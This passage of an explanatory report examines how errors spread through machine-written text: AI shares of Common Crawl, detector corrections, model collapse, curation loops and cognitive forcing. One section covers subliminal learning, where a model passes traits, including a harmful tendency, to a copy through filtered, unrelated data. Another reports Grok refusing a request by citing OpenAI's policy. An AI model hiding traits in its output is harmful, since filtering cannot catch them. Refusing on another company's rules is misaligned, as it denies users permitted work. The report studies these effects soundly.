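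The calculation gives averages, and a single error can easily spread more or less than that. Suppose reviewers catch each copy independently. Even at a 70 per cent catch rate, there is a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) that they catch all five of the first copies, and about a 32 per cent chance that the error eventually dies out by luck.

It also assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch. Beck and colleagues measured detection rates of 82 per cent for mistyped figures and 31 per cent for errors that only someone who knows the rules can spot. If each error were copied five times, R would be 0.9 for mistyped figures and about 3.5 for the errors that require knowledge of the rules, so an organisation's typing errors could die out while its wrong rules spread.

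The number of copies varies even more. Most documents are never copied, but tens of thousands of people used Elsevier's template. When an error is in a template or database, correcting the source is likely to achieve more than reviewing each copy more carefully.

The calculation also leaves out new inventions. Suppose that R is 0.75 and models add ten new faulty documents in every round. The number of new faulty documents per round then settles at 40 (10 ÷ 0.25) instead of falling to zero. If the number of inventions doubles, so does the total, even if people copy as before. Something like this could explain the rise in fabricated references in 2025, given how few of Xu's invalid references recur. If so, deterrents aimed at the original author can also help. Tay reports that arXiv has introduced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain invented references or other obvious evidence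 that nobody checked what an AI wrote.

Nobody has measured m or c for fabricated references. In Xu's survey, 77 per cent of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, which suggests that c is low. But reviewers can also remove an error by rejecting a paper for another reason, without noticing the error. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged at least one reference in 30 per cent of the publicly available submissions from February 2025, and in 18 per cent of the papers accepted at the conference linked to that round. This drop is only weak evidence that review removes false references, because most flags are false alarms, only about a sixth of the submissions were public, and authors often send a rejected paper elsewhere.

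Finally, the share of copies that reviewers catch can change as an error spreads. Xu and colleagues argue that a nonexistent paper looks more credible with every citation, which would make later copies harder to catch. Copies can also become easier to catch once people recognise the error. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles every week for known signs of fraud, now looks for "vegetative electron microscopy". A new paper that contains the phrase is therefore much more likely to attract attention than one published in 2021.

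## How much public text is machine-written

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably reached language models through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a non-profit organisation. The organisation adds pages through *web crawls*, in which a program downloads a page, follows its links to more pages and repeats the process. It completes a crawl about once a month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion each month.

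Most developers of language models use Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, as training data. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60 per cent of GPT-3's training data. If many pages in a crawl are machine-written, new models will learn partly from the output of older ones unless developers filter those pages out.

### Five million pages from 71 crawls

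The most thorough estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers ranked domains (site addresses such as example.org) by PageRank because a simple random sample would have contained few pages from the web's most important sites. PageRank scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how important those domains are.

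They divided the ranking into six tiers and drew 20,000 domains from each crawl, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier. They then picked random pages within each domain and weighted the results so that every kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the crawl.

A page was eligible if it had at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), because detectors are unreliable on shorter passages. About 58 per cent of captured pages were long enough. Visokay and colleagues counted both pages that a model had written and pages that it had only edited.

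By this definition, 23.6 per cent of eligible pages contained AI text in August 2026, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

### Correcting for detector errors

These figures are estimates of the true share, which can differ a lot from the share of pages that a detector flags. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI pages that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human-written pages that it leaves unflagged. The implied shares of AI code in popular projects came from a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, which in its general form is

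true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity flags 8 per cent of pages. The true share of AI pages is then about 5.7 per cent. Out of 10,000 pages, the detector correctly flags 517 of 575 AI pages and wrongly flags 283 of 9,425 human ones, so more than a third of its 800 flags are wrong. Correcting for detector errors can also raise an estimate. With 60 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, the same 8 per cent implies a true share of about 12 per cent.

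*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars, a detector that looks for text that language models can predict unusually well. The paper's method wrongly classified a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written, because the Bible appears often in the models' training data.

Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages in those crawls and 28.5 per cent of the pages that mixed English with another language. Among English-only pages, it wrongly flagged 5.2 per cent on .com domains and 2.2 per cent on .edu domains, so uncorrected figures would exaggerate the difference between companies and universities. To check that these were false alarms, they ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

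They measured sensitivity on collections of text known to come from models. Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of the AI texts in one large English collection but only 36 per cent of those in other languages. Their statistical model extends the formula above with different error rates for different kinds of page and results from Binoculars for pages that contain English.

### Which sites have the most

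| Kind of page | Estimated share with AI text, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Best-connected tier of domains | 11.6% |
| Least-connected tier of domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |

Government and university sites have the least AI text, although some official documents contain it, as the footnotes in the children's health report showed. Differences in page language, page length or how well connected the sites are could explain part of the gap with .com sites. If every category had the same mix of these characteristics, the estimates would be 26.4 per cent for .com, 7.5 per cent for .gov and 7.0 per cent for .edu, which is still a large gap. The adjusted figures for .gov and .edu are less certain because most of the combinations of language,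 length and connectedness in that mix do not occur in the sample from those domains.

The best-connected tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, while the least-connected tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Growth in AI text since December 2021 is only moderately concentrated in the two lowest tiers, which account for 79 per cent of it but also hold about 70 per cent of all eligible pages.

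The gap between English-only pages and pages without English widened from 0.6 percentage points in February 2023 to 6.5 in January 2025 and 15.8 in August 2026. Between January 2025 and August 2026, English-only pages gained 10.8 points a year, compared with 4.8 for pages without English.

The size of the gap is uncertain. More than half of the pages without English are in languages for which Visokay and colleagues had no test texts, and the estimate for pages without English ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 per cent across reasonable versions of their model. English-only pages had a clearly higher share in all of those versions.

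### How much the estimate depends on assumptions

After 2021, a rise in flagged pages can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and researchers no longer have crawls without AI text that they can use to distinguish the two. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after the last crawl without AI text, and then stayed the same. Under that assumption, 15 versions of the model gave overall estimates between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent. A model that assumed the error rates never changed gave 27.7 per cent and fitted the data much worse.

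In a smaller trial, the researchers let the error rates keep changing, and the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9 and 22 per cent, depending on how much change they allowed. They think this version counted real growth as false alarms, which is plausible given how quickly people have taken up chatbots. Still, the published interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent does not include this uncertainty.

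The overall figure depends mainly on Open Pangram, because the second detector, Binoculars, provided little independent support. Binoculars caught 34 to 73 per cent of the AI texts in the test collections, but it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged.

The model also estimates that 0.8 to 4.9 per cent of pages, depending on the tier, contained AI text in 2019, when hardly anyone was publishing it. The corrected figures therefore probably still include some false positives, which makes the rise of 21.7 percentage points since December 2021 somewhat more reliable than the total of 23.6 per cent.

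### Why other studies report 10, 35 or 50 per cent

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied pages that the Internet Archive had recently captured for the first time.

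| Study | What it counted | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters, AI-written or AI-edited | 23.6%, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | 10%, July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35%, July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages, AI-written or AI-assisted | About 35%, mid-2025 |
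| Graphite | Newly published English articles, mostly AI-written | 49.9%, early 2026 |
| He and Govindan | Whole sites with mostly AI-written prose | 20.9%, January to July 2026 |

The largest disagreement is between Visokay's estimate of 32.8 per cent for English-only pages and Pew's 10 per cent for English pages. Both studies ran the Open Pangram detector on pages from Common Crawl. Unlike Visokay, Pew included short pages and gave the detector all the text on a page, including menus and other standard wording. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13 to 19 per cent of English pages if they had done the same. That whole range is above Pew's figure, although they write that it "brackets" the figure.

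Different cut-offs may explain some of the remaining difference. Pew's cut-off flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay's flagged 4.5 per cent of old English-only pages. Pew also reported the flagged share without correcting for AI pages that the detector missed.

Pew's 10 per cent and 35 per cent come from the same crawl, but the higher figure leaves out pages older than ChatGPT. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. Pew's figures for official sites are based on even fewer pages. In the first half of 2026, it flagged 0.76 per cent of 669 .gov pages, or five pages.

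Graphite, a marketing agency, counted only articles and lists, which are easy to generate in bulk, and excluded shop pages, forums and most other parts of the web. It averaged the results of three detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), an earlier version of the study used a single detector with a false-alarm rate of 4.2 per cent, and its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average.

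Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth over the same period. Both can be right, because Visokay and colleagues measured everything in the crawl, not only new articles. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of a crawl each year and AI writes half of them. A total share of 10 per cent would then rise to 18 per cent after one year, 24 after two and 30 after three, even though the share among new pages never changed. The growth would slow as the total approached 50 per cent, so a flat share of new articles cannot explain lasting acceleration.

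He and Govindan classified a site only if it had at least 15 suitable pages, and judged those pages together. This reduced false alarms to 0.12 per cent of human-written sites in their tests. They consider their estimate of 20.9 per cent a lower bound because their detector misses text from the newest models.

Counts of pages and sites also don't measure how many people read them. In about two thirds of 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, He and Govindan found at least one mostly AI-written site in the top 20 results. Graphite reports that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies covered different searches and counted different things.

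### Accuracy and human checking

None of the detectors measures whether a page is true. A model can write a correct page, and the insecure snippet that spread through Android apps predates the chatbot era. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the monthly share of AI text and how common false claims were, but they did find that AI pages were more alike in meaning than other pages.

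In the accuracy test, fifty people each checked claims from five pages, so they covered at most 250 pages across 33 months, or seven or eight a month. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate increase in errors. The test also compared whole months, so it does not directly measure the error rates of AI pages and human pages.

A flag also doesn't show whether a person checked the text. In one set of tests, Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent of texts that people had written with a model. It flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the model had produced less than a quarter of the words. A leaflet that a pharmacist wrote and a chatbot polished can therefore count the same as a page that nobody read before publication.

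### From a crawl to training data

Developers discard most of a web crawl before training. For GPT-3, they reduced 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl data to 570 gigabytes. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the steps used to build FineWeb, the public training dataset in which researchers found one page of deliberate nonsense. FineWeb's makers extracted the text, removed adult sites, kept pages that a program recognised as English, and filtered out repetitive or low-quality text and near-duplicates. FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only the 1.3 trillion tokens rated most educational.

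This filtering could raise or lower the share of AI text. Bulk pages from obscure sites may fail the quality checks, which would lower the share. But the program that scores pages for FineWeb-Edu was trained on a language model's ratings, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score. Fluent machine prose might therefore pass more easily than a knowledgeable person's rough notes.

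Filters of this kind are also poor at finding errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that FineWeb's language filter was 98.5 per cent confident that the nonsense page was English. In another test, a set of code filters kept 93.6 per cent of the output from Poison Fountain, a tool that supplies faulty code to AI crawlers. But an audit found defects in about two thirds of the samples it examined. The 23.6 per cent figure describes what developers can download, and the share in their training data may be quite different.

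Common Crawl also cannot reach pages behind a login, inside an app or on sites that block its crawler, so all these estimates leave out internal policies, patient records, private codebases and most workplace forms. The patient leaflet is the only one of the invented hospital's documents with the wrong interval that could appear in a crawl.

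## What retraining does with output people have selected

Machine-written text on the public web is usually there because someone asked for it, read at least part of it and decided to keep it. When developers collect these pages for training, their data reflects those decisions. Early research on retraining left out this selection, and it shows what a model loses even when nobody chooses among its outputs.

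### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse, the decline that can follow repeated training on model output. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles that data.

Rare information is lost mainly through sampling. Suppose one patient leaflet in 1,000 mentions a certain side effect, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. A developer then trains the next model on 1,000 leaflets generated by the first. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, neither the next model nor any later model in the chain can learn about the side effect. Imperfect training and limits on what a model can represent add further errors.

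Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. Each model read passages from the original articles and predicted the next 64 tokens, and those predictions became the next model's training data. Perplexity on real text (lower is better) started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when the researchers discarded the original training text. It rose only slightly when they kept a random 10 per cent of that text in each round.

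### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two ways of retraining small language models on simple children's stories: replacing the training set with each model's stories, or adding those stories to everything collected so far. Replacement made the models worse at predicting the original kind of story, while accumulation left them as good as before or better. Models trained on a wholly synthetic set that grew to the same size as the accumulated one still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit did not come from size alone.

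A simplified mathematical model, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, explains the difference. Let ε be the error of the first model. With replacement, every round adds another ε. With accumulation, the newest batch in round i is only 1/i of the data, so its noise adds just ε/i². The total after n rounds is

ε × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64ε. The last row of the table is an added calculation for comparison, and all three figures assume large batches.

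| Training data of the tenth model | Approximate error |
| --- | --- |
| Only the ninth model's output | 10ε |
| The original batch plus nine synthetic batches | 1.55ε |
| Ten batches of real data | 0.1ε |

Accumulation prevents the error from growing without limit, but the nine synthetic batches teach the tenth model nothing new about the world.

Much of the dispute that followed comes from different definitions of collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It compares a mixture with the same amount of real data and counts a lasting loss as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that keeps growing. The middle row of the table counts as collapse only under the first definition. *Position* (2025), a paper about what "collapse" means, points out that the real share also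 falls towards zero under accumulation, so a fixed share of real data is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

Accumulation does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does for sufficiently well-behaved models, but also gives examples of models that collapse despite it. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse* (2025), Ott found that the simple models used in this research collapse unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain the old data. In one of Gerstgrasser's experiments, with images of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and later models stopped generating details such as glasses.

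The "original" children's stories in the language experiment also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset, but it doesn't show that human writing has special value.

### Synthetic data in recent pretraining

Developers now add synthetic text on purpose, including in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out when this helps. They used a model to rephrase web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, and to write new textbook-style chapters on topics taken from the web.

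Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. When there was plenty of data, mixing one third rephrased text with two thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster. Training on textbook-style text alone did notably worse than training on web text. Making one third of the mix textbook-style helped after about 20 billion tokens, but making it two thirds hurt.

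The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the synthetic text, because the ordinary web text had not gone through the usual filtering. Kang and colleagues also tested only one round, so their models never learned from text written by other models in the experiment. Still, these results make it hard to argue that any synthetic text ruins a model.

The measure of success was how well a model predicts text, which is weak evidence of whether it learns true statements. Rephrasing a text keeps its content, so an encyclopedia-style version of the invented hospital's leaflet will probably still give the figure as six weeks.

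### When people choose what to keep

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only pictures that users chose in this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues use this example in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) to study *curation*, people's choice of which outputs to keep.

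Suppose that a model produces K outputs, x₁ to x_K, and that r(x) is the appeal of output x to the person choosing. The choice rule is

P(keep x_k) = e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K))

A more appealing output is more likely to be kept, but the choice remains partly random. If one of four drafts has an e^r of 1.5 and the other three each have 1, the person keeps the more appealing draft with probability 1.5/4.5, or 33 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if all four were equally appealing.

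The next model trains on the outputs people kept, and the process repeats. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r measures an output's appeal, rises in every round as long as the outputs differ in appeal, and that it rises more when they differ more. Eventually the model produces only the most appealing outputs the first model could produce. When people choose from a very large number of options, retraining has the same effect as training the first model directly on human preferences, with a limit on how far it can move from the first model that loosens each round.

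The proof assumes that preferences stay fixed and that each new model learns the selected data perfectly. Its central quantity, r, measures appeal, so correctness matters only as far as it affects appeal. If two drafts of a discharge form differ in layout and in the interval for the blood test, a doctor who doesn't check the interval will choose by layout. Selection can then spread the wrong interval because it came with the better layout.

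Ferbach and colleagues found a similar side effect with small pictures of ten kinds of object, using an image classifier in place of human selectors. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. In a second test, the classifier favoured any picture it could identify confidently. That rule did not directly favour any kind of object, but some kinds are easier to identify, and the mix became more and more uneven. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the ten kinds stayed roughly equal, although the average appeal still rose.

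### A toy model of one habit

A toy model shows how quickly a weak preference could spread a quirk, such as a favourite phrase. It uses invented numbers and is the K = 2 case of the rule above.

A share p of a model's outputs have the habit. People look at two outputs at a time and keep one. If exactly one of the two has the habit, they keep that one with probability w. Both outputs have the habit with probability p², and exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p), so the share among the kept outputs is

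new p = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

The next model reproduces this share exactly. With p = 0.10 and w = 0.6, the share rises to 0.118 after one round and 0.139 after two. It passes one half in the twelfth round, even though people choose the habit only six times out of ten when they have a choice.

Now suppose that a fraction h of the training data is human text without the habit. The share in each round is then (1 − h) times the result above. While the habit is rare, each round multiplies it by about 2w(1 − h), so it dies out once h exceeds

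1 − 1/(2w)

With w = 0.6, that threshold is one sixth, or about 17 per cent.

| Human text without the habit | Share with the habit after ten rounds | Long-run share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43% | 100% |
| 10% | 17% | 44% |
| 25% | 3% | 0% |

About three quarters of the web pages in the crawl estimates had no AI text, well above the 17 per cent threshold. But that threshold rises to 75 per cent if people pick from four outputs and always take one with the habit when they can. An internal codebase may also contain far less human text than the web does.

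The habit can survive in human writing too. If half the training data is human text and 2 per cent of that text has the habit, the share settles at about 2.5 per cent instead of zero. People who pick up a phrase from a chatbot and use it in their own writing would raise that level.

People's preferences may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models people whose tastes shift with the output they see, and identifies drifting preferences and lost variety as the main risks. In the toy model, if familiarity raised w from 0.6 to 0.7, the share of human text needed to eliminate the habit would rise from 17 to 29 per cent.

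### When selectors can recognise errors

If the habit is an error that people tend to notice, w is below one half and selection makes the error less common. With w = 0.4, an error in 10 per cent of outputs falls to 8.2 per cent after one round and 6.7 per cent after two, even with no human text in the training data. If people can't see the error and it is unrelated to anything else they like, w is exactly one half, and selection neither spreads nor removes it.

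*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) studies this better kind of selection. In their theory, a model produces labelled examples, some with wrong labels, and an imperfect judge decides which to keep. Keeping only the examples whose labels match the judge's own can prevent collapse in cases where training on all of them would cause it.

Which examples are best to keep also depends on the model that produced them. With an excellent judge, it is better to keep hard examples from a strong model and easy ones from a weak model. A model retraining on its own flawed output is a weak source, so keeping easy examples is the relevant rule for preventing collapse.

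Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on image classification and used it to interpret published results in mathematics. In one of those results, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples solved 56.7 per cent of competition problems, while a model trained on the full pool of 59,000 solved 53.3 per cent. Mathematics suits this approach because a judge can often check the final answer. A popularity vote among people who have never read the guideline would be a poor way to check the hospital's follow-up interval.

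### When the model itself amplifies a bias

The toy model assumes that if a habit appears in 12 per cent of the training data, it will appear in 12 per cent of the trained model's output. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when this assumption fails. In their example, two thirds of the women in a set of photographs of healthcare workers are nurses and one third are doctors, and the pictures don't show which is which. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label every woman a nurse. If people post those labels online and a developer trains on them, the next dataset will contain an even higher proportion of nurses. A model that instead chooses "nurse" two thirds of the time leaves the proportion unchanged.

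In their general version, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If training on a dataset adds at most δ to the bias already in it, and δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the total increase in bias can never exceed

δ × (m + k) / m

If δ is 2 percentage points and models label four fifths of the new examples, the bias can grow by at most 10 percentage points, however many rounds of retraining follow. Fresh human labels and a model that reproduces its data faithfully both limit this growth.

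The limit is useless when δ is large. In one experiment, Taori and Hashimoto used photographs of activities such as cooking, in which about 70 per cent of the people were labelled female. The first model labelled 90 per cent as female. After 16 rounds, the share labelled female was 97 per cent when models labelled four fifths of the new pictures, and 95 per cent when they labelled half.

The effect of retraining on a language model depends heavily on how the program picks the next words. Taori and Hashimoto compared ordinary random sampling with *beam search*, which looks for the most probable continuation, and counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

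Shumailov and colleagues used beam search in their collapse experiment, which may have made the damage worse than it would be with chatbots that sample. Gerstgrasser's results also suggest this, since models trained on generated data that replaced the earlier data deteriorated faster when the sampling was less random.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate growing bias from general decline. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model on professional biographies it had written itself. They measured how unequally it recognised the occupations of men and women, and tested its general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after reading three real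 examples.

| | Before synthetic training | After one round | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender gap score, continued biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Gender gap score, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| MMLU, continued biographies | 42.1% | 42.0% | 32.1% |
| MMLU, new biographies | 42.1% | 40.6% | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the fairness gap widened while general knowledge hardly changed. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. In the second version the gap nearly returned to its starting point, perhaps because the model had become worse at recognising everyone's occupation. Perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each round's own training data, so it could improve simply because the text was becoming more predictable.

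### Two models with different audiences

Ferbach's theory covers one model and one fixed set of preferences. Models on the web also learn from each other's output, and their users may want different things. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that under these conditions, more curation can make a model worse by its own users' standards.

They consider two models that repeatedly train on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic data and curated synthetic data, some of it from the other model. They define a model's *alignment* as the average score that its users' preferences give its outputs on a set of test inputs. Their main theorem rests on several assumptions:

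- Each model's training objective has a single best solution and changes smoothly.
- A small change in either model causes only a small change in the data.
- These effects are weak enough, relative to the training objectives, that repeated retraining settles at one stable point. A large enough share of real data is one way to ensure this.

Zhang and colleagues then calculate how the stable point moves when one model receives slightly more curated data. Large neural networks don't satisfy the first assumption, but the researchers also tested the idea on real image generators.

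The paper illustrates the effect with a numerical example in which one model writes captions and another draws pictures. With these numbers, however, retraining would never reach the stable point, because each full cycle would enlarge some deviations by a factor of about 1.64. A simpler invented example avoids this problem.

Let A be a quality of captions that users want, such as liveliness, and B a quality they don't notice, such as precision. More curation directly raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1. The picture model learns from the captions, and the caption model learns from the pictures in turn. Suppose that this loop passes half of any change in B back to B and 0.9 of it to A. At the stable point,

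B = −1 + 0.5B, so B = −2

A = 1 + 0.9B = −0.8

Users selected for livelier captions but ended up with duller ones, because the loss of precision came back through the other model. If that link were 0.3 instead of 0.9, A would end at +0.4 and curation would help.

In the image experiment, an automatic score favoured warm colours when selecting pictures for one generator and cool colours for the other. Half of each training set was real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated pictures to the warm model's set of 8,000 in each round. When no more than 30 per cent of the warm model's synthetic data came from the cool model, the additions brought it closer to its users' preference for warm colours. When the share was larger, they moved it further away.

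That reversal is less surprising than the one in the theory, because the extra curated pictures included many from a generator with the opposite taste and reduced the share of real pictures from 50 to 40 per cent. The users of two companies' chatbots probably have much more similar preferences. But such conflicts do exist. A marketing department and a hospital pharmacy could select very different text, and both could publish it where the same developers will collect it.

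### Traits passed on through unrelated data

People can select for or against a habit they can see, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After removing any output that referred to the trait, they trained another copy of the same model on the numbers. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the copy then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A harmful general tendency passed through numbers in the same way.

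Gisler and colleagues instructed a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences on other subjects. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training a model on the rest raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points compared with training on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. Even paraphrases of insults about dolphins raised it by 18 points. The effect varied a lot between animals. It was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance.

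Skills can also pass between copies of a model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled copy's answers to unrelated questions. A different model trained on such answers scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as its control's 9.3 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions. One model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same instructions as in training and 13 per cent when given none, compared with 9 per cent originally.

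Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then produced the effect without LoRA in a model with 160 million parameters, so LoRA is not always necessary. They also found far weaker transfer between different models. Among students that showed more of the trait than every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student started as the same model. It was 0.8 points when the two had different starting parameters and had received their original training data in a different order.

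These experiments are a warning to developers who train a model on large amounts of output from a closely related model, because removing suspicious words from the data may not remove the trait. They are much weaker evidence about models trained on web text, which comes from many people and many different models. One model's hidden pattern would make up a tiny part of that text.

### Inherited habits in deployed models

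Some chatbots have identified themselves as another company's product or cited its rules. In December 2023, xAI's chatbot Grok refused a request, citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT output and that the company had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on web data. His account is some of the most direct evidence available because he had access to the training process, but xAI also had a reason to describe its use of a competitor's output as accidental rather than deliberate.

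Developers may instead have trained a model on another model's answers deliberately. They often do this because it costs less than paying people to write answers, as Zhang and colleagues note. DeepSeek's V3 model also identified itself as ChatGPT in late 2024, and OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI models' output. V3 could have picked up the self-description from public pages, from answers collected directly, or from both.

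A model may give the wrong name even if it wasn't trained on machine-written text. People have written a great deal about ChatGPT, so its name is a likely continuation when a model completes a sentence about which chatbot it is. Many developers supply the right name in the standing instructions. Nief and colleagues quote the default instruction for one family of models, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Without such an instruction, a model may give the most common name. A product may also run another company's model under its own brand.

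Shared phrases and coding patterns are even harder to trace. Two companies whose users like the same style could select for it independently, as in the toy model. Their models could also have learned it from the same human authors.

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is better evidence that an odd phrase can pass from public text into several companies' models, because those models would be unlikely to invent it independently. But the phrase probably began with scanning software or a translation, so it does not show that one language model picked up a habit from another. A model did invent the package name `react-codeshift`, but even if a later model produced it, that model might have combined the same two real names on its own.

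A developer could directly test whether a model inherits a habit from web pages by training two otherwise identical models, one on a normal web collection and one on the same collection without the pages that contain the habit. If only the first model showed the habit, those pages would be the cause. Outsiders can't run this test on the large commercial models.

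## Ways to stop errors becoming fixed

Most organisations cannot change how a developer trains its models, but they control the earlier steps that turn an answer into procedure. In the earlier model of checking, holding reviewers accountable raises L, what a reviewer loses if an error gets through, and a tool that finds the source lowers c, the time and effort checking takes. Other measures make a missed error easier to remove.

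### Deciding before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that pushes people to think a question through instead of accepting the first plausible answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI, one version hides the model's answer until people have recorded their own. The invented hospital's software would ask the doctor for the blood-test interval before showing her the draft.

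Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance significantly more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. But participants tended to trust and like a system less when its design helped them perform better. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so a hospital can't count on the method to help the staff least inclined to check.

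Later tests are less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them consult GPT-4, which was right on 75 per cent of them. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half first had to read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

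Helping people catch a model's wrong answers may not improve their overall accuracy if they also start to doubt its right ones. If the model is right three times in four, a loss of 3 percentage points in people's accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of 9 points on its wrong ones.

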